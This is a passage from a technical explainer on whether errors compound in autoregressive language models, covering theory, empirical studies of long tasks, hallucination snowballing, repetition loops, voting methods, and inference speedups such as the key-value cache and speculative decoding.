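The post's author replied that this kind of difference doesn't make a text wrong. Each step has to make sense given what came before, but the model doesn't need to match, word for word, a passage that a person might have written, just as a student can learn from a teacher without becoming a copy of that teacher. By the end, Razied largely agreed and was less convinced that language models were doomed.

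The disagreement is then about how well a model predicts after its own unusual prefixes, which an argument about probabilities alone can't settle. He and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in short passages of prose, which supports the post's argument. Razied's chess example is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4 eventually confused the positions of the pieces in a game that Razied set up. But Razied's estimate of the data needed to fix the problem looks too pessimistic, because reinforcement learning now lets models practise on their own mistakes without anyone writing the corrections by hand.

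### Do only some tokens matter?

Another reply to LeCun is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text into key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and all the others, which mostly follow from grammar and nearby words. With k key tokens, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

They argue that the error rate for ordinary tokens, e_non, approaches zero as the context grows, so the chance of a correct text depends almost entirely on k. That chance then varies greatly with how fast k increases. The table assumes that ordinary tokens are always right and that each key token has a 1% chance of error. A text of 100 tokens has nine key tokens in every row, so its chance of being correct is 91%.

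| Growth in the number of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 9 | 91% |
| In proportion to the logarithm of length | 18 | 83% |
| In proportion to the square root of length | 90 | 40% |
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the first three patterns, reasoning that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of important decisions. But their main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays the same at every length, the last row applies and the decline is exponential, though slower than in LeCun's formula. The measurement supports the idea that a few tokens matter most, but doesn't show that their number grows more slowly than the text.

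They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer. In earlier work, this raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. The gain is weak evidence against exponential decline, because if a model is right only 37% of the time but its wrong answers are all different, the right answer still wins the vote.

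Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation". No single benchmark has yet measured k and the two error rates together, so the predicted curves remain hypotheses. The framework is still useful because it identifies a measurable quantity, the number of risky decisions in texts of different lengths.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning treats the same problem more formally. As in the work of Arora and colleagues, the model learns to imitate human writers, who serve as the expert.

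*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if a model trained to copy an expert errs at a rate ε in situations the expert reaches, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most roughly T² · ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a copy that never recovers makes an average of 4.9 wrong decisions over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the average number of wrong decisions. A copy that recovers immediately averages only 0.1 wrong decisions over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

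If a whole answer scores either 1 or 0, a mistake can lower the score by at most 1, however many steps follow it. The bound then shrinks to T · ε. For 100 tokens at the same error rate, that is 10%, close to the 9.5% chance of at least one error that LeCun's formula gives.

One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. On-policy distillation applies the same idea with a stronger model as the expert. In theory, total error then grows only in proportion to length, provided the expert can recover from a single wrong step with little further error.

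### Comparing whole texts

Later work replaced the error rate per token with a measure for whole texts, the Hellinger distance. For each possible text, take the square root of its probability under the real distribution and under the model's, subtract one from the other and square the result. Adding these up gives the squared distance:

D² = sum over texts of (√p − √q)²

The squared distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. Suppose the correct probabilities of "New York" and "Los Angeles" are 0.5 each, and a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The squared distance is about 0.01, so D is about 0.1. A model that chooses the two words separately, and so writes a nonexistent city half the time, has a D of about 0.77.

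For any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a program passes its tests, the model's average can be at most the distance D below the average for real texts. KL divergence is less convenient here because it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text that actually occurs.

Using this measure, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors need not grow with length at all. Their result assumes that the true distribution is one of the candidates that training can choose from. With N candidate models and m training texts, the model with the lowest next-token loss satisfies

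D² ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the texts does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0034 and D at most 0.058. The average score is then within about 6 percentage points of the expert's, whether the texts are 100 or 100,000 tokens long. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, but similar results hold for infinitely many candidates.

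The proof is simplest when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Until the copy first differs from the expert, both follow the same path. The chance that they ever differ is therefore the same whether one follows the expert or the copy, so it can be measured on the expert's path, where training takes place. Next-token loss adds up over the whole text, so a longer text gives more evidence about which candidate is correct. The error rate per token falls as the training texts get longer, whereas e in LeCun's formula is constant.

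For the result to hold, the set of candidates must include the true distribution and must not become more complex as texts get longer. Transformers help here because they use the same weights at every position, whereas a separate network for each position would bring back the dependence on length. The total score must also have a fixed limit. If every token adds to the score and the expert makes random choices, as human writers do in effect, the number of training texts needed can grow with the square of the length.

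Experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agreed with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, models trained to imitate an expert network did no worse relative to it as the task became longer. In a simple language task, where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the gap between model and expert grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to be a more complex network for longer bracket sequences.

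### When no available model is exact

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can grow with length when the true distribution is not among the candidates. Even if one candidate has a small squared distance from the true distribution, next-token training may choose another whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the length.

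An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one training text in 1,000 is in Welsh and the rest are in English, and that training can produce only two models. Model A predicts English perfectly but gives every Welsh token half its true probability. Model B predicts Welsh perfectly but is slightly off on every English token, with a KL divergence of 0.0006 each.

For texts of 1,000 tokens, model A's errors add an average of 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss per text. Model B's add about 0.6, so training favors B. But A's output is almost indistinguishable from real text, since A can make errors only in the rare Welsh texts.

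| Text length | Squared distance, model A | Squared distance, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.28 |

B has a lower training loss than A at every length, and the gap widens as texts get longer. A's long runs of poor predictions in a few texts greatly increase its loss, but further errors in a text that is already wrong add little to the distance. B's tiny errors add little loss per token but affect nearly every text.

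Rohatgi and colleagues proved that changing the objective doesn't remove this weakness if training still works token by token. For any such objective, there are a true distribution and a set of candidates for which the squared distance exceeds the best possible by a factor proportional to length. They also showed that next-token training does not do much worse than this, as long as no candidate gives far too little probability to a token that really occurs. So, in theory, errors can grow in proportion to length.

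Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every token-by-token objective has the weakness, but they note a caveat. In their construction, the best candidate's squared distance is 2^(−n) for texts of n tokens, so at 100 tokens it would still be far too small to notice after being multiplied by 100. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the weakness causes large errors in practice.

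In principle, a method can avoid compounding errors by comparing candidate models on the probabilities they give to whole texts. But it must find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. For a simplified kind of autoregressive model, Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can do much better than an error factor that grows with length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can reduce this factor, but only gradually.

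### What this means for deployed models

Human text probably falls outside the case that Foster and colleagues analysed. It includes difficult puzzles followed by their solutions, and Lin and colleagues' work on logical formulas suggests that no network of practical size could predict all such text exactly. The results of Rohatgi and colleagues therefore fit real models better. How much those results matter depends on how closely the best available network can match human text, which nobody knows.

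These bounds compare a model's output with its training text, not with the truth, so a model that matched that text perfectly would still repeat human mistakes as often as people make them. The bounds also assume that the training texts are as long as the outputs, and a model that has seen mostly short documents may do worse when it writes a very long one.

The bounds also apply only to models trained by imitation. Deployed models usually go through reinforcement learning as well, which can teach them to recover from errors. Many can also run code or look things up as they work, which can give them outside evidence that something is wrong. Either would raise b in the two-state model.

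Writing out intermediate steps can also help by changing which distributions a model can produce. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) analyses an artificial language in which distant parts of a text depend on one another. A model that sees only its most recent output can't reproduce that language exactly, but it can recover the true distribution with an exponentially smaller memory for reasoning.

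## What happens when a model reads its own mistakes?

Errors can grow with output length, but theory doesn't establish how fast they grow in real models. In experiments on long repetitive tasks, accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. When the prefix contains a false claim or a repeated sentence, a model tends to produce more of the same. But models can recover, sometimes by rethinking an earlier step and sometimes with outside help, such as a vote among several attempts or the result of running a program.

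### Accuracy on longer and longer tasks

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (November 2025, since revised), Hou, Zhou and colleagues measured the decline by giving five models tasks that repeat one simple operation and have a single right answer. In the first task, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next one in a short alphabet, so with the letters A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. The second is adding two long numbers. The third, from quantum physics, is multiplying two strings of symbols called Pauli operators, position by position, while keeping track of an overall factor. For example, X times Y gives Z and a factor of i.

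An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, and the models could not use a calculator or run code. The table gives the length, in letters, digits or operators, at which half the answers were correct.

| Model | Letters (alphabet of 13) | Addition | Pauli operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |
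| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | not tested |

The lowest figure was 7, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet. The data ruled out the exponential decline in LeCun's formula for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than an exponential curve. Hou and colleagues describe it with the formula

SAR(N) = exp(−β0 · N · α^(N−1))

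where SAR, the sequence accuracy rate, is the share of answers of length N that are entirely correct. β0 is the error rate on a task with a single step, and α is the factor by which the error rate per step grows when the task gets one step longer. When α is 1, the formula gives an ordinary exponential decline. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a small excess over 1 matters a great deal once N is large.

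For example, β0 = 0.001 and α = 1.02 give a drop nearly as sharp as the sharpest one measured. The last column shows an exponential decline with the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Fitted formula | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 70% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% |
| 150 | 6% | 34% |
| 200 | 0.003% | 24% |

The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Hou and colleagues tried three other two-parameter formulas, and all of them fitted about as well. One of these, a stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves. The four formulas agreed to within 15% on the length at which accuracy reaches one half, so this length is more reliable than α.

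Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But their score doesn't measure what happens after a mistake, because an answer fails at its first wrong symbol, whatever the model writes next. The faster decline therefore means models make more first mistakes in longer tasks, perhaps because they lose track of their position in a long string.

Mistakes could still contribute in two ways. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an error there could affect the answer. The models also solved ten problems in each reply, so a mistake in one could affect the next. The models might have reached greater lengths than the table shows if each reply had covered only one problem, since the answers to ten problems of length 100 take up about 1,000 symbols. Hou and colleagues leave the cause open.

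Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, handled longer Pauli strings when it multiplied them in separate pieces. The length at which half its answers were correct rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the pieces. Even when every piece was correct, it got the final answer wrong 18% of the time with two pieces and 24% with three.

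### Defending an early mistake

In some cases one mistake clearly leads to others. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) argue that GPT-4 wrote the false multiplication to fit the answer it had already given, not because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

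A model can end up justifying a wrong answer because it gives the answer before the reasoning. People often answer a question with "yes" or "no" and then explain, and models learn to do the same. Checking whether a large number is prime takes more steps than a Transformer can do in the single forward pass that produces the first word, so that word is partly a guess. Once it is in the prefix, a coherent explanation has to agree with it, even if it is wrong.

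Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 500 questions about prime numbers, 500 about US senators and 500 about whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and was right on 17% of the questions, while ChatGPT was right on 40%. The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about each false claim from its own explanations. GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

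The accuracy figures are weak evidence of general ability, because all the questions in a set had the same right answer, and a model that tended to give the other answer would fail nearly all of them. The recognition rates may also be somewhat inflated, since the right answer to most of the follow-up questions was "no". But the models had often answered "yes" to the original questions about senators and flights, so a general preference for "no" can't explain the whole pattern.

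Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate to zero on questions about senators, to 10% or less on prime numbers and to 30% or less on flights. The answers that were still wrong continued to show snowballing. For GPT-4, about 95% of them contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference.

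### Do newer models still build on false claims?

Today's reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so they no longer have to justify a guess made in the first word, but they can still make mistakes in the reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes reasoning models that state a fact wrongly partway through a solution but give it correctly when asked for it alone. As models improve, errors from missing knowledge become rare, but many errors of this kind remain.

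Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how false claims cluster in long factual answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was false 74% of the time after a true claim and roughly 80% of the time after a false one, or 1.08 times as often. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and roughly 50%, or 1.71 times as often. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was more accurate in both situations, but its error rate rose more after a false claim.

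Some of this clustering probably has nothing to do with the model reading its own text. A model that knows little about a person's early life will make several mistakes in a row on that subject. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. But neighbouring claims are usually about the same subject, so this removes only part of the problem.

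*PHRBench* (2026) runs a more controlled test by adding a passage to each of 460 questions on science and programming. The passage is either true or contains one deliberate error. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, and explicitly corrected the error in only 4% of its replies, which averaged about 45 tokens and so left little room for a correction. Larger models within a family corrected the passage more often. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 26% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 235 billion.

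These errors came from the prompt, so the test measures how much a model relies on text it is given, which may differ from how much it relies on text it wrote. In a conversation, the model reads both its own earlier replies and the user's messages. In *HalluHard* (2026), models made up more information in later turns of a conversation when the task required citing sources. GPT-5.2 did substantially better than GPT-5. For models that already reason before they answer, more reasoning did not consistently help.

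### Repetition loops

Models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a Transformer about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, it wrote a sentence placing the South Crater on the edge of the northern highlands, then repeated it over and over. In the human-written articles, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

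To find out why, they copied a sentence such as "I love oranges" into the prefix up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with each copy until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though ordinary sentences reached a high level sooner.

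A model can often lower its training loss by copying earlier text, because names and set phrases recur in real documents. Human text contains almost no loops, so training seldom penalises a model for continuing one.

Whether a model keeps repeating a sentence depends heavily on the decoding rule. Suppose a repeated sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. No other token can be more probable, so greedy decoding repeats the whole sentence. Sampling repeats it with probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. But if earlier repetitions have raised each probability to 0.99, sampling repeats the sentence about 82% of the time. This fits the finding in *Penalty Decoding* (2023) that the self-reinforcing effect is strong with greedy decoding and that sampling reduces it.

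Training can also reduce repetition. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on deliberately repeated sentences, training it to give each further copy a lower probability. The model repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on normal text did not get worse.

Newer models still sometimes have this problem, and in reasoning models it can take the form of repeating the same faulty argument. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists incorrect reasoning loops among their known failures. Less capable models show something similar. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a puzzle in which each reply had to contain a single move. Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 times, while replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten and often went in circles.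 The length may not cause the errors, since a confused model takes longer to reach an answer.

### Corrections a model makes by itself

Models can learn to correct themselves through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned to go back to an earlier step and try another approach without being shown examples.

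When a model backtracks in this way, the wrong step stays in the prefix, followed by text that rejects it. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, remove the step instead. During training, their program divides the model's output into segments and measures the model's uncertainty in each one, mainly by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the program erases the segment and the model rewrites it from the same prefix. The threshold rises with every attempt, and after a set number of attempts the program keeps what the model has written.

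They trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with models trained by other reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| GRPO, a standard method | 43.3% | 45.8% |
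| Best other method | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| With erasing | 48.5% | 51.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, and erasing scored between half a point and four points higher than the best alternative. Erasing did not increase the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve. The competition has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be noise, although erasing also had the best average on the other six sets of math problems.

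In either kind of training, a program compares the model's final answers with the correct ones. Such training is easiest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify. After training, no outside program checks the model's reasoning as it writes an answer.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error, because a model can be confidently wrong. In Chakrabarti's tests, the entropy of the model's predictions jumped at the first false claim, then halved within one token. The gap between its predictions and those of a larger model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti also tried a detector called semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its score was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run. A model's uncertainty is therefore most useful at the first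 mistake, and a later check may miss the claims built on it.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues showed that a fairly weak model can complete a very long task if each step is small and is chosen by a vote among the model's answers. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models answering in a single reply usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost always failed with more.

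Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call, so the model never reads its earlier reasoning. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, explains that isolating the steps this way removes the errors that build up from a model's own context.

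For each move, the program asks the model several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance that the correct move wins the vote is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The system has to win every vote, so its chance of solving the whole puzzle is its chance of winning one vote raised to the power 1,048,575. With an error rate of 0.1% per reply, a small lead in the voting greatly increases the chance of solving the puzzle.

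| Lead needed, k | Errors per step after voting | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. With a lead of k = 3, MAKER made every move correctly.

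The arithmetic depends on errors being independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time at a particular position, the wrong move can win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini attempt 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, more steps had two wrong replies than expected by chance. The program therefore discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of such steps. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

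Voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because the votes come from the same model. But a separate program has to divide the task, count the votes and keep the record of the position. Here people also supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step. The method works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one, and a wrong vote is hard to correct because the next call receives only the result. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time, not whether it can find a strategy.

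### Outside checks and longer tasks

A stronger model can also be used to check a smaller model's output. Chakrabarti had a stronger model compute its own next-token probabilities while a smaller model wrote. Where the two models' probabilities differed strongly, the program lowered the probability of the tokens with the most unusual differences. Depending on the model, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer and barely changed its length. Applying the correction only in the gap after a false claim still prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have come next. This is the best evidence that reading a false claim helps to cause another, because the topic and the text before the gap stayed the same. A practical drawback of the method is that the stronger model must run alongside the smaller one.

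Agents that write software can check their work more easily, because they can run their code and read the error messages. These messages enter the prefix along with the agent's own text, but the model doesn't generate them, so they can reveal mistakes that the agent would miss by rereading its work.

Agents can also complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an analysis for METR, conclude that public models are still improving quickly at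 skills used in AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

Suppose an agent has the same chance in every hour of work of making a mistake it never corrects. With a horizon of one hour, that chance would be 50%. With a horizon of 20 hours, it would be about 3.4%.

METR's results don't show whether agents now make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. Each model's exact time horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the speed of improvement changed by less than 10%.

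The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a program can check, where an agent can often test its own work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

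## Why is one token at a time slow, and what speeds it up without changing the output?

An autoregressive model needs a separate forward pass for every token it writes. On current chips, each pass spends most of its time moving the model's weights out of memory and very little on arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but no single answer arrives any sooner. Speculative decoding speeds up a single answer by having a faster model guess several tokens ahead and having the main model check them all in one pass. The output distribution stays exactly the same, but the speedup shrinks as the server gets busier.

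### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass. It can do this because all the prompt's tokens are already known, which is also why training can run in parallel. The output at the last position gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

The second phase, called decode, is the generation loop described earlier. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes one pass, while a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes.

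### The key-value cache

The simplest program would process the entire prefix again in every pass. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it would process 1,000 + 1,001 + ... + 1,499 = 624,750 token positions. The key-value cache reduces this to 1,499.

In each layer, a Transformer computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much weight later positions give the token, and the value is the vector they add to their weighted sum. The causal mask makes a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The program stores them in a cache, and each new pass processes only the newest token and looks up the keys and values of earlier ones. According to *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian research institute imec, nobody generates text without this cache, because the chips would spend their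 time repeating computations.

Attention still has to read the whole cache in every pass. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, the total work for n tokens is proportional to n in the feed-forward layers, which handle each token separately, and to n² in attention.

The cache also takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, every one a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

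32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same figure, along with 320 KiB per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Once the prefix reaches about 123,000 tokens, the smaller model's cache takes up as much memory as its weights. Every request needs its own cache, so cache memory often limits how many requests a chip can handle at once.

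### Why memory sets the pace

In every pass, the chip has to move all the weights from its memory to the units that do the arithmetic. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 1 byte each, on a chip that reads 3.35 TB per second:

70 GB / 3.35 TB per second = 0.021 seconds

One request therefore gets at most about 48 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) describes model size divided by memory bandwidth as a hard limit on the speed of autoregressive generation.

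The arithmetic takes far less time. *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates that one pass would have to process about 295 tokens before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. By that estimate, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds out of the 21, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the pass. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, so the true idle share is somewhat lower.

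The same estimate explains why processing a prompt is much faster than generating text. The arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 0.07 seconds in a single pass, but generating 1,000 tokens takes at least 21 seconds.

Reading the cache adds to the 21 milliseconds. At 320 KiB per token, a 20,000-token prefix adds 6.6 GB of reads, or about 2 milliseconds per pass. A model too large for one chip must also send intermediate results between chips, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* counts this network time separately from arithmetic and memory reads.

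Since the arithmetic units are mostly idle, processing more tokens in a pass adds relatively little time. For example, a 256-token step in DiffusionGemma takes only 3.2 times as long as a one-token step.

### Serving many users at once

Batching is the usual way to fill the idle time: one pass adds a token to each of several answers. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that reading the weights takes a fixed amount of time, shared by the whole batch, while the time for reading the cache varies. In the 70 GB example, a batch of eight reads the weights once and produces eight tokens, so the total can reach about 383 tokens per second, though each user still gets at most 48.

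In practice, each user's text arrives more slowly as the batch grows. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, measured ordinary autoregressive generation with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 8,192.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
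|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 176 |
| 8 | 1,144 | 143 |
| 16 | 1,933 | 121 |
| 32 | 2,796 | 87 |
| 64 | 3,662 | 57 |

Total output rose 21-fold, but each user's speed fell by two thirds. The caches probably account for much of that slowdown. This model needs 144 KiB of cache per token, so 64 half-finished requests hold about 48 GB, three times the size of the weights, and every pass has to read all of it. A batch of 128 did not fit on the chip, because its caches would have needed 174 GB by the end and the Nvidia H200 used for these tests has 141 GB.

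### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to speed up one answer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced it at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same core idea.

A model can check an existing text in a single pass, just as it reads a prompt. So a smaller draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model's probabilities determine which ones to keep. This works because many tokens are easy to guess. Chen and colleagues give the example of the common programming idiom "for i in range(len(arr)):", which a small model can complete almost as well as a large one.

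With a draft length of γ, each round has these steps:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one at a time. The program records q, the probability that the draft model gave to each.
2. The main model runs once on the prefix and the draft. This gives its own probabilities, p, for each drafted position and for the position after the draft.
3. Going from left to right, the program keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q).
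4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1.
5. If the program has kept the whole draft, it draws one more token from the main model's probabilities for the next position.

Each round adds between one and γ + 1 tokens, so the main model never needs more passes than in ordinary generation. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a model with 97 million parameters generated a 38-token sentence in nine passes, helped by a draft model with 6 million parameters.

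The program has to discard every token after a rejected one because the draft model chose them based on text that included the rejected token. Each token still depends on the ones before it, as in ordinary generation.

### Why the output distribution stays the same

After "The cat" in the earlier example, the main model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "ran" 0.4. Suppose the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. It then proposes "sat" too often, and rejecting some of its proposals corrects for this.

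| Drafted word | Chance of drafting it | Chance of keeping it | Drafted and kept | Drafted and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ran | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The difference p − q is −0.2 for "sat" and 0.2 for "ran". Only "ran" has a positive value, so it always replaces a rejected token. Its total probability is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and "sat" stays at 0.6, as in the main model.

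Drawing the replacement from p itself would be wrong because "sat" already has its full probability of 0.6, and the draw would add another 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, for a total of 0.72.

The general proof follows the same steps. The chance that the draft model proposes a token x and the program keeps it is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Let β be the sum of these chances over all tokens, so that 1 − β is the chance of a rejection. The positive part of p − q is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) for each token. These values add up to 1 − β, so rescaling divides them by 1 − β. The chance of a rejection followed by x is then

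(1 − β) · [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − β) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

Adding the two chances gives p(x).

This holds at every position, given the tokens already kept, so by the chain rule the whole text has the main model's distribution. It holds for any draft model, even one that guesses at random, so a poor draft model reduces speed but not quality. The method also works with temperature and top-p sampling if the program adjusts both distributions before comparing them. With greedy decoding, the program keeps a drafted token only if it is the main model's most probable token.

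The proof requires q to be the actual probability with which the draft model chose the token. Sahoo and colleagues found a violation of this requirement in the code for another method, I-DLM, which always drafts the most likely token but then applies the rule for sampled tokens. In the cat example, such a program would always draft "sat" and keep it 75% of the time, so it would output "sat" with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6. In their tests, I-DLM's sampler scored 63.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.7% for ordinary generation. A correct sampler scored 68.7%, which is within the margin of error of ordinary generation.

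Rounding in the hardware can also change the text. Liu and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding and no speculative decoding, the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same prompts ranged from 674 to 737 tokens, depending on the batch size. The differences with speculative decoding were similar in size and went in both directions.

### How many tokens each pass yields

Suppose the program keeps each drafted token with the same probability, α. It gets to the second token only if it kept the first, so the chance of keeping at least k tokens is α^k. Each round also adds one token that doesn't come from the draft. The expected number of tokens per round is therefore

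1 + α + α² + ... + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or 3.36 tokens.
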